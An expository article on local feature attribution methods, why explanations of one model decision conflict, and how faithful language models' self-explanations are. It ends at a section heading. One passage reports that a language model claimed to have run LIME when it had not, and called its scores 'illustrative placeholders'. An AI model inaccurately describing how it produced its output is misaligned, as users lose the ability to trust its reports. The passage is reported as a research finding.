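# When Explanations of a Machine Learning Model's Decisions Contradict One Another, and What That Does to Trust

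## Local explanations and the ways two of them can conflict

An explanation of a machine learning model's decision is an account of why the model gave its output. Suppose a bank trains a model on the records of past borrowers and uses it to score new applicants. The model takes in a list of numbers about each applicant, called features (income, existing debt, missed payments and so on), and returns a probability that the applicant will repay. If the probability is too low, the bank refuses the loan, and the applicant may reasonably ask why. The bank may be unable to tell her, because the score may come from hundreds of decision trees or millions of multiplications that even the engineers who built the model cannot trace to a reason. A model whose computation is too complex, or too closely guarded, for a person to follow is called a black-box model.

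The usual way to explain a model's decisions is to run a separate method on it after training, without changing the model. The result is called a post-hoc explanation. It is also local if it covers only one decision, such as rejecting a particular applicant, and makes no claim about how the model treats applicants in general. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), local post-hoc methods are currently the most prominent way to get an explanation.

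Many of these methods produce a feature attribution, which gives each feature a signed number for its contribution to the output. Suppose the model puts the average applicant's chance of repaying at 70% and this applicant's at 40%. An attribution might split the shortfall into minus 25 points for debt, minus 15 for missed payments and plus 10 for income. The average applicant serves here as the baseline, the reference input (or set of inputs) against which the method measures contributions. The three numbers add up to minus 30, the whole gap between the two scores, and this property has the name completeness. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define it formally. With $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input, $\phi_i$ for the attribution of feature $i$ and $\mu$ for the distribution of baseline inputs, an attribution method is complete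 if it always satisfies

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X).$$

With a single baseline input $x'$, the right-hand side is just $f(x) - f(x')$.

### Five ways to attribute one decision

Five methods appear often in this literature, and they are easier to compare on a toy model from Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The model multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. The input is $(1, 1)$, so the output is 1. One can read the model as a crude loan score in which income and credit history count only in combination.

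The gradient is the simplest of the five:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The derivative with respect to feature $i$ measures how fast the output would change if that feature moved very slightly from its present value. In the toy model, it is 1 for each feature. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to image classifiers. They reasoned that close to any given image, a network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the derivatives. They took the absolute derivative at each pixel (the largest across the three colour channels, for a colour image) and arranged the values in the shape of the image to make a saliency map, which is a feature attribution shown as a heat map. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes maps that keep the sign,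 which usually show red where a pixel raises the score and blue where it lowers it.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpret the product as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. It therefore measures roughly how much of the output depends on the feature having its present value rather than zero. In the toy model, each feature again gets 1. The method is not complete, because the two attributions sum to 2 although the output is only 1 above its value at zero.

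Both of these methods look only at the slope where the input happens to lie, and the slope can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the case of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its single feature goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns nothing to the only feature there is. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, collects slopes along the whole straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input:

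$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients measures how much of the output's change builds up through feature $i$ as all the features move together from baseline to input. The method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the total change in output, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, it gives each feature of the toy model one half. The baseline represents the absence of the input's content, and for images Sundararajan and colleagues propose a black image. In practice, the integral is approximated by an average over about 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

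LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no derivatives and no access to the model's insides. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start by describing the input as a list of components that one can switch on or off, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. The method switches off random selections of components and records the model's output for each altered input $z$. Then it fits a simple model $g$, usually a linear one with few terms, to those outputs. Altered inputs close to the original count for more:

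$$\arg\min_{g} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $z'$ is the on/off version of $z$, $D$ is a distance, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The attributions are the coefficients of $g$, the short weighted sum that best imitates the model on inputs resembling this one. For the toy model, using all four on/off combinations, Euclidean distance and no penalty, each feature gets an attribution of about 0.73 if $\sigma$ is 1 and about 0.56 if $\sigma$ is 2.

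SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players. For any coalition $S$ of features, let $v(S)$ be the output one would expect knowing only the features in $S$. With $d$ features in the set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

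$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket holds what feature $i$ adds to a coalition that lacks it. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. A SHAP value is therefore how much feature $i$ moves the expected output, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. In the toy model, if zero stands in for an unknown feature, whichever feature comes first adds 0 and whichever comes second adds 1, so each averages one half. Together, the SHAP values account for the gap between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy three conditions: the attributions add up to the output (local accuracy), a missing feature gets zero, and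 a feature's attribution does not fall when its contribution grows. An exact calculation needs $2^d$ coalitions. Fast exact algorithms exist for tree models, but for other black boxes the software usually works from a sample of coalitions.

A counterfactual explanation instead names a change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed 4,000 less. Research on recourse looks for the smallest such change. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, points out that this change is specific to one model and may differ if the bank deploys another.

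### Trust and faithfulness

Ribeiro and colleagues presented explanation as a way to decide whether to trust a prediction. In their example, a doctor's software predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can then use medical knowledge to judge whether to accept the prediction. They treated trust in a whole model as a separate question, and proposed answering it by reading explanations of a selection of the model's decisions. One of their test cases shows why this might reveal problems that an accuracy score misses. A text classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training, but LIME's explanation of one decision rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic.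 "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

All of this depends on the explanation being faithful, meaning that it matches what the model actually computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and warn that researchers often confuse the two. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, but the highlights would not show how the model reached its decisions. So neither people's approval of an explanation nor their improved performance with it can establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think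 the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, such as one a judge relies on when software predicts reoffending. They also doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, because an approximation loses information by definition, and they would rather measure how faithful an explanation is.

An interpretable-by-design model, such as a short decision tree or a sum of a few weighted terms, needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for its own computation to serve as one. Lundberg and Lee accept that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, and use approximations only for models too complex for that. Jacovi and Goldberg cite Cynthia Rudin's case for preferring readable models to black boxes with separate explanations, but caution that someone still has to check the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable".

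### When a difference is a contradiction

Two explanations contradict each other only if they answer the same question differently. Sarpong and Commey's toy model shows how easily the question can change unnoticed. Integrated Gradients splits the attribution evenly between the two features when the baseline is $(0,0)$, but gives all of it to the second when the baseline is $(1,0)$. If the features are income and credit history in a loan decision, they share the attribution when the applicant is compared with someone who has neither, and credit history gets all of it when the comparison is with someone who already has the income. Both answers are correct because the comparisons are different. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a meaning for an absent feature, a path between baseline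 and input, and a way of perturbing the input.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, reach a similar view by a different argument. They show that eight popular methods, including all five above (SHAP in its sampling-based form), fit a simple linear model to the black box around the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood over which they fit this model and in how they measure its error. The gradient's neighbourhood is vanishingly small, while LIME's contains inputs with whole components missing.

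The refused applicant probably wants to know what to change before she applies again, and the bank's letter is unlikely to mention a baseline. If she receives two different lists, each headed "main reasons for refusal", they conflict as far as she can tell. She seems right to object to the heading, but whether the methods themselves conflict depends on what the bank varied between the two lists. There are four cases to distinguish.

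SHAP might rank debt first for the refused applicant while LIME ranks missed payments first. Of the practitioners interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% had run into such disagreements in their daily work. Usually the two methods disagree because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that both explain the same output number over the same features, then comparing their baselines and how each defines an absent feature, then measuring the sampling error in each. They would call the disagreement substantive only if everything matches and a difference remains.

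A single method can give different explanations of the same decision when it is run twice or with other settings. LIME draws its altered inputs at random, and sampled versions of SHAP draw coalitions at random, so a second run can return different numbers. These results contradict each other because the question is the same in both runs, and at least one run has missed the value that the method would reach with unlimited samples. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise because distant samples carry little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sources of uncertainty in LIME's fitting that users should not overlook. Changing a setting changes the question, even though the method's name stays the same. In the toy example, moving $\sigma$ from 1 to 2 lowered each attribution from 0.73 to 0.56 because it changed which inputs count as similar.

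**Two equally good models, one decision.** The bank could have trained a different model that refuses the same people. Thackshanaramana describes a defendant whom two models both rate as high-risk. The explanation of one, a set of decision trees, puts prior convictions first at 38%, while the explanation of the other, a logistic regression, puts age first at 42%. Each explanation may be faithful to its own model, in which case they contradict each other only as statements about the defendant. Some tests of explanation methods would still count the difference against the method. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Sundararajan and colleagues require identical attributions only when two networks' outputs agree on every possible input, which is easier to defend. Two credit models that agree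 on last year's applicants may disagree on many other inputs. Retraining a model from a new random start belongs under this heading too, since it produces a new model.

A reinforcement learning agent acts repeatedly, following a policy it learns by trial and error. The policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, and a state is the situation it faces at one step, described by features. *TREX* (2026) applies the same vocabulary to such agents, with local explanations for single decisions of the policy. Researchers have used LIME and SHAP to explain an agent's action in one state, but *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) stresses that an agent's states follow one another in time, and a decision may depend on a plan or on something that happened much earlier. A driving agent may brake for the car ahead and, seconds later, for a red light.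 The explanations of these two decisions need not agree.

The harder case is an explanation that changes between two nearly identical states while the action stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg list a common assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under that assumption, such an explanation would count as unfaithful. *STACHE* (2025) offers a way to find these cases, at least where states are discrete. Its search algorithm maps the connected region of states around the current one in which the policy chooses the same action, and finds the smallest changes to the state that alter that choice. If the explanation changes within the region, a change of action cannot be the reason.

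## How often explanations of the same decision disagree

The disagreement problem got its name from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, which Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues released as a preprint in 2022 and published in a journal in 2024. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 (the 84% mentioned earlier) had often seen the methods disagree.

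Interviewees also described what they count as a disagreement. Most said that two explanations disagree when they have different top features (84%), when a feature pushes the output up in one and down in the other (76%), or when the top features are in a different order (72%). A smaller majority (64%) compared the relative importance of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score. Hardly anyone compared the attribution numbers themselves, and all but one of the 25 thought the numbers were not comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP divides up the model's output. One participant had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and would have trusted the model's prediction only if given the first explanation.

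### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, all of which are lower when explanations disagree more. To see how the measures differ, suppose a model rates a defendant as high-risk and two methods explain the rating. Method A ranks prior convictions first (raising the score), age second (lowering it) and length of stay in jail third (raising it). Method B ranks age first (lowering the score), prior convictions second (raising it) and the seriousness of the charge third (raising it).

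Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that the two explanations have in common. If $T_k(A)$ is the set of the $k$ features with the largest attributions in $A$, ignoring their signs, then

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)|}{k}.$$

With $k = 3$, the two lists share prior convictions and age, so feature agreement is 2/3. The next three measures keep the denominator and count fewer features in the numerator:

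- Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both explanations. Both shared features do, so the value is again 2/3.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it holds the same position in both lists. Prior convictions and age have swapped places, so the value is 0.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same sign and the same position, and is also 0.

The last two measures ignore the top $k$ and compare how the explanations order a set of $n$ features that the user selects. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. When there are no ties, it is

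$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of features that the two explanations put in the same order. To apply them here, suppose that A ranks the charge fourth and B ranks the jail stay fourth. Each of the four features is then one place away from its rank in the other list, which gives a rank correlation of 0.6. Four of the six pairs keep their order, so pairwise rank agreement is 2/3.

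The same two explanations therefore score anything from 0 to 0.67, and a report that "the methods disagree" means little without the name of the measure. Measures based on rank can exaggerate small differences. If A gives prior convictions 0.31 and age 0.30, and B gives them 0.30 and 0.31, the methods barely differ, but rank agreement treats the swap as complete disagreement. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) makes this objection to rank correlation for text classifiers and recommends Pearson's $r$, which compares the sizes of the attributions and gives higher agreement between the same methods. That may well be the better statistic for comparing methods, but a person who reads only the order of the reasons, as most of the interviewed data scientists did, will still see two different lists.

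Even randomly ordered lists agree to some extent. One dataset in the study has seven features, and Krishna and colleagues mostly compared the top five. Two random top-five lists drawn from seven features share 71% of their members on average and never less than 60%. Random rankings also agree on half of all pairs on average. So in that dataset, feature agreement of 0.7 or pairwise agreement of 0.5 would be no better than chance.

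### Results on tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, which make 15 pairs. Five of them are the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP. The sixth, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input. They applied these to four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Models | Decisions explained |
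|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Predict whether a commercial risk score rates a defendant high or low, from 7 features | Logistic regression, neural network, random forest, boosted trees | 1,482 |
| German Credit | Predict a loan applicant's credit risk, from 20 features | The same four types | 200 |
| AG News | Assign a news sentence to one of 4 topics | Recurrent neural network (LSTM) | 7,600 |
| ImageNet classes, with images from PASCAL VOC | Name the object in a photograph | Convolutional neural network (ResNet-18) | 1,449 |

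The four gradient-based methods need derivatives, so only LIME and KernelSHAP could be used on the tree models. To keep sampling noise out of the comparison, Krishna and colleagues raised the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much. For COMPAS, they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 coalitions of the seven features, which gives exact Shapley values. Sampling noise therefore cannot explain much of the disagreement they found.

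On the COMPAS neural network, most pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning that the features one method ranked high tended to be those the other ranked low. The journal version reports this for 14 of the 15 pairs, and the preprint for 10. These counts include any pair that conflicted for some defendants, so they don't show that the pairs conflicted on average. The gradient and SmoothGrad usually agreed, as did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but the methods in one of these pairs disagreed strongly with those in the other. This pattern fits Sarpong and Commey's point that different methods often compute different quantities.

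Disagreement was stronger on German Credit. Krishna and colleagues note that twenty features allow many more possible rankings, so two methods are less likely to produce the same one. They also found that disagreement on the neural networks was about the same as on the logistic regressions, or higher. They suggest that a complex model is harder to approximate, so each method may make different errors. That is a guess, since nobody had a correct explanation to compare the methods with.

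On the news sentences, the comparison covered the top 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so fewer than one in ten of the top words held the same position in both explanations. Two random orderings of an average-length sentence would give a rank agreement of about 0.02. Some pairs agreed more on which words were in the top 11, with a feature agreement of 0.61 between the gradient and gradient times input. KernelSHAP was the outlier, with rank correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with the other methods, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME.

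Agreement in the study was both highest and lowest on images. LIME and KernelSHAP explained each photograph by scoring regions marked out in advance, and their rankings correlated at 0.90. The gradient-based methods scored individual pixels, and Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had almost no correlation (0.001). Krishna and colleagues infer that disagreement may depend on how finely the image is divided. This seems plausible, but the two comparisons also used different methods, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from scoring pixels rather than regions.

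Agreement also depends on the type of network, so two methods that agree closely on one model may disagree on another. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) had already found this for text in *Order in the Court*. They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (which traces differences from a reference input back through the network) and two fast approximations of SHAP on five language datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. The average was 0.27, which means that two methods put about 63% of word pairs in the same order. The average was 0.43 for an older recurrent network but only 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. The clearest example is Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, whose tau on sentences from film reviews was 0.87 for the recurrent network and 0.05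 for DistilBERT.

Neely and colleagues argued that other researchers had been wrong to treat a new method's agreement with established methods as evidence that it was faithful. A ranking of words reflects only a small part of what the model does, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. For example, if two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, it is unclear which should rank first. Low agreement therefore does not show that all the methods are bad or identify which ones are, and high agreement would not show that they are good.

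These figures all compare different methods, but a single method can also explain the same decision differently each time it is run. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) measured how often this changes the top reason. The experiment ran KernelSHAP five times on each decision of a neural network, with a random sample of baseline inputs. On German Credit and a diabetes dataset, the feature with the largest average attribution came first in 96–97% of runs. On another credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit, it came first in only 70%, so a bank that ran the method again could give a refused applicant a different main reason. Measuring the distance between the runs' attributions, treated as lists of numbers, did not reveal these changes, because the distance hardly ever exceeded the threshold for a notable difference.

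### How practitioners chose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also studied what people do when two explanations conflict. They recruited 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, of whom 20 had used explanation methods in their work. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS neural network's decisions. Both explanations in a pair were for the same defendant and showed bars for all seven features. The researchers asked participants to assume that the model had correctly predicted high risk. Participants judged how much the two explanations agreed and, unless they saw complete agreement, said which one they would rely on.

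Participants said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of their answers. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends" instead of choosing an explanation, often because they wanted more information or had no grounds for preferring either. When they did choose, they picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7.0% of those that involved it. Industry participants favoured SHAP more strongly than academics did (80% against 60%).

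Few of the reasons had to do with whether the explanation matched the model. A third of the answers cited a method's general merits, such as its theory, its stability or how recent the paper was. Another 32% said that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better, and 23% said that LIME and SHAP were the right tools for tabular data. Intuition is the most worrying of these reasons. It selects for what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, and it works worst when the model has a fault that an explanation should reveal. If a model relies on race, an accurate explanation will look wrong to someone who expects it to rely on prior convictions, and that person may dismiss the evidence of the fault. At least one participant, however, noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data.

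Of the 19 participants who answered questions about their own work, 14 had met disagreements between explanations. Seven of the 14 followed personal rules, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software, and five had no way of deciding. Only two proposed to measure which explanation was more faithful. A later survey of researchers and practitioners, *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), suggests that the difficulty has lasted. Of its respondents, 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it.

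The samples are small, and 12 people took part in both the interviews and the choice study, so the 84% and the 14 out of 19 are not independent estimates. The 68% does not measure how often explanations disagree in ordinary use, because Krishna and colleagues selected the examples. The main text of the journal version says they selected for high disagreement, but its appendix says they chose, for each pair of methods, the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated best. If the appendix is right, participants judged most of the examples to conflict even though the agreement in them was unusually high. Either way, the study recorded preferences and had no correct answers to compare them with, so it does not show whether participants were right to favor KernelSHAP.

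### Language models that explain their own answers

A user can ask a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to explain its own answer instead of using a separate method. This self-explanation takes almost no extra computation because it comes in the same response, whereas a post-hoc method may have to query the model hundreds of times with altered inputs. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* The task was to decide whether two database records describe the same thing, such as a record for a Nikon D850 camera with a full-frame sensor and one for a Nikon D750. They used three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B), ten datasets and three styles of prompt. One prompt only described the task, one asked for step-by-step reasoning and one supplied ten worked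 examples.

Each model had to give a yes-or-no answer, a score for each feature's contribution, and a counterfactual explanation. It did so at the attribute level, where a feature is a whole field of the record, such as the camera's model name, and at the word level, where a feature is a single word, such as "D850". Teofili and colleagues averaged the word scores within each field and compared the resulting ranking of fields with the ranking the model had given directly. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was often close to zero, so the explanations conflicted about which fields had mattered.

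The averaging may cause part of that conflict. If one word in a ten-word title scores 0.9 and the others score zero, the title averages only 0.09 and ranks below a one-word field that scores 0.2, even though the title contains the decisive word. The post-hoc method CERTA did not do especially well on this comparison either. Its average correlations for the three models were weak, between 0.15 and 0.35, but they were all positive, which was better than the results for the self-explanations.

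Other checks do not depend on averaging. Changing the style of prompt often changed the order in which the model ranked the fields. Tau between prompts was mostly between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. The scores also fitted poorly with the counterfactuals from the same response. At the word level, for every model and prompt, on average no more than 5% of the words that a counterfactual changed were among those the model had scored highest. An attribution and a counterfactual answer different questions, so some mismatch is legitimate. But if the model gives "D850" the highest score and its counterfactual reverses the answer by changing some other word, a user will struggle to reconcile the two.

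Consistent explanations can still be unfaithful, so Teofili and colleagues also tested the explanations' feature scores against the model's behaviour. They removed the highest-scored 10% of features, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and measured how well the model still matched records using the F1 score, which combines the share of claimed matches that are right with the share of true matches that the model finds. The faithfulness score is the area under the resulting curve. Despite the name, a lower score means a more faithful explanation, because removing the features that the model needs worsens its performance quickly and leaves a small area. Self-explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.32, while the post-hoc methods consistently scored below 0.1 and so were more faithful by this measure.

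Teofili and colleagues tested the validity of counterfactuals by making the prescribed changes, running the altered records through the model again, and counting how often the answer flipped. At the attribute level, validity was between 0.63 and 0.81 for self-explanations and between 0.82 and 1 for post-hoc methods, which here include the hybrid methods described below. So 19% to 37% of the models' statements about what would have changed their answer were false. The post-hoc methods' higher scores are less impressive than they look, because these methods alter the records until the answer flips and so test each counterfactual before reporting it, whereas the language model guesses without testing. CERTA's perfect score of 1 on every dataset follows largely from this search method.

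Validity also doesn't measure how large the change is. A bank could tell the refused applicant that it would have approved her if she had earned ten million a year and owed nothing. That explanation is surely valid, but it doesn't help her. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found that language models give similar explanations. They chose tasks with two to four features, such as predicting whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, so that they could query the model on every possible input and find the smallest change that would flip its answer. OpenAI's o3 gave valid counterfactuals every time. But when it had to change a house from below that price to above it, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house in the dataset, with the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

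Mayne and colleagues then asked the models for the smallest change that would flip their answers. On a task about predicting income, average validity across seven models fell from 97% to 36%, because the models now made changes that were too small. Even with this instruction, the models found an exact smallest change in only about 15% of cases. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording, so randomness in the answers does not seem to explain the failures.

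Teofili and colleagues asked the models how they arrived at their scores and read 20 answers from each. ChatGPT-5 usually replied that it had run LIME, and gave the formula for weighting samples, but in several answers it described the scores as "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb and said that it had not run the full algorithm. Llama named different procedures for different records. None of the three had carried out a formal attribution method. These replies are themselves self-explanations, so they are weak evidence about what happened inside the models, but they contain clear contradictions.

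*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also questions the faithfulness of self-explanations, but argues that existing tests do not suit them, partly because asking for an explanation can change the model's answer. Two prompts may then produce two different decision processes, each with its own explanation. Testing by removing features also favours methods such as CERTA and LEMON (a relative of LIME), which build their scores by altering or masking features.

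*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a different kind of test. It tested whether reading a model's self-explanation helps a second model predict what the first will do on related inputs. The explanations raised prediction accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. So self-explanations carry information about how a model decides, even if they are often wrong about a particular word or the exact change that would flip an answer.

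Teofili and colleagues used that partial information in a hybrid method called Ellmer. It collects self-explanations under all three prompts, keeps the features that appear in them most often, and restricts a post-hoc method's search to those features. Its explanations were nearly as faithful and valid as those of the full post-hoc methods, with as little as a tenth of the computation.

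## Why methods give different answers about one decision

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how such disagreements arise. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 4x_1 - x_1^2 + 2x_2,$$

where $x_1$ is the applicant's existing debt in thousands and $x_2$ is the amount, also in thousands, by which her monthly income exceeds the average. A little debt raises the score, perhaps because it shows that she has borrowed before, but beyond 2,000 any further debt lowers it. An applicant who owes 3,000 and earns 1,000 more than average is at the point $(3, 1)$ and scores 5.

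| Method | Debt | Income | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −2 | 2 | How fast would the score change if the feature rose slightly? |
| Gradient times input | −6 | 2 | What would the feature contribute if its present slope held all the way from zero? |
| Integrated Gradients or SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 2 | How much of the gap between her and someone with no debt and an average income comes from the feature? |
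| Integrated Gradients or SHAP, baseline (2, 0) | −1 | 2 | How much of the gap between her and someone with a debt of 2,000 and an average income comes from the feature? |
| Straight-line fit, debts from 2 to 4 | −2 | 2 | What is the trend among applicants with debts close to hers? |
| Straight-line fit, debts from 0 to 3 | 1 | 2 | What is the trend between no debt and her debt? |

The slope of the score with respect to debt is $4 - 2x_1$, which is −2 at her debt of 3, and multiplying the slope by her debt gives −6. The debt terms $4x_1 - x_1^2$ equal 0 at no debt, 4 at a debt of 2 and 3 at a debt of 3. Her debt therefore adds 3 points relative to the first baseline and subtracts 1 relative to the second. The last two rows fit a line to evenly spread samples, much as versions of LIME for numerical features do. Between debts $a$ and $b$, the best-fitting line has a slope of $4 - (a + b)$.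 Every row attributes 2 points to income because the score is linear in income and she is one unit above the baseline.

Every number in the table is correct. The gradient shows that a small repayment would raise her score, and the baseline of (0, 0) shows that she would score 3 points less with no debt. Gradient times input is correct only about the tangent line at her position. If she took it as the effect of having no debt, she would expect to score 11, but the model would give her 2.

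The borrower could be misled if she takes the answer to one question as the answer to another. If she is told that her debt counts −2, she might repay all of it, and her score would fall from 5 to 2. If she is told that it counts +3, she might borrow another 1,000, and her score would also fall to 2. Her best move is to repay 1,000, which would raise her score to 6.

### One procedure with different neighbourhoods

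Han and colleagues write the simple model $g^*$ that each method fits to the black box $f$ around the input $x_0$ as

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

Here $\xi$ is a random disturbance of the input, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution of $\xi$ (the neighbourhood), $\mathcal{G}$ is the class of simple models, and the loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$. LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on and off and compare the outputs of $f$ and $g$, but they weight the combinations differently. The gradient-based methods compare their slopes instead. The gradient method and SmoothGrad add random noise to the input, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input multiply it by a random fraction.

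In the loan example, multiplying the applicant's debt by a fraction $\xi$ turns the debt terms into $12\xi - 9\xi^2$, whose slope is $12 - 18\xi$. The single number closest to a varying slope, in squared error, is its average. If $\xi$ ranges from 0 to 1, the average is 3, the answer from Integrated Gradients. As the range shrinks to values just below 1, the average approaches −6, the answer from gradient times input. The two methods give opposite signs only because they average over different ranges.

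Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. If an explanation fits the model closely on one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any simple model could achieve over all inputs. For debts from 0 to 4,000, every straight line misses the loan score by at least 2 points somewhere. The tangent at 3,000 is almost exact nearby but misses by 9 points at zero debt. The theorem shows only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and that neighbourhood may not matter to anyone. It rules out a method that is best for every purpose, but one method can still be best for a given purpose.

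To choose among methods, Han and colleagues propose a test called model recovery, which requires an explanation to return the model's weights when the black box is itself linear. With continuous features, the gradient and SmoothGrad pass. LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input fail because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. This is a weak reason to reject them, because the test favours methods that measure sensitivity over methods that measure contribution. If the applicant earned 5,000 above average, the gradient would still give income 2, while Integrated Gradients would give it 10, which is the number she needs if she asks how many points her income earned her.

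Their experiments show that a test of faithfulness also has a neighbourhood, set by how the test alters the inputs, and that this choice largely determines which method does best. The researchers explained 100 predictions of a neural network trained on World Health Organization data to predict life expectancy, then altered the features that each method had ranked as least important. If an explanation is good, this should barely change the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when the alteration set features to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when it added random noise.

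Integrated Gradients and SHAP can disagree even when they share a baseline. They match in the loan example because debt and income contribute separately. In the function $x_1^2 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the features interact. Integrated Gradients gives them 2/3 and 1/3, while SHAP gives them 1/2 each, because Integrated Gradients moves both features together and SHAP switches them on one at a time. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement to how methods treat interactions like this one and how they treat correlated features.

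### Marginal and conditional SHAP

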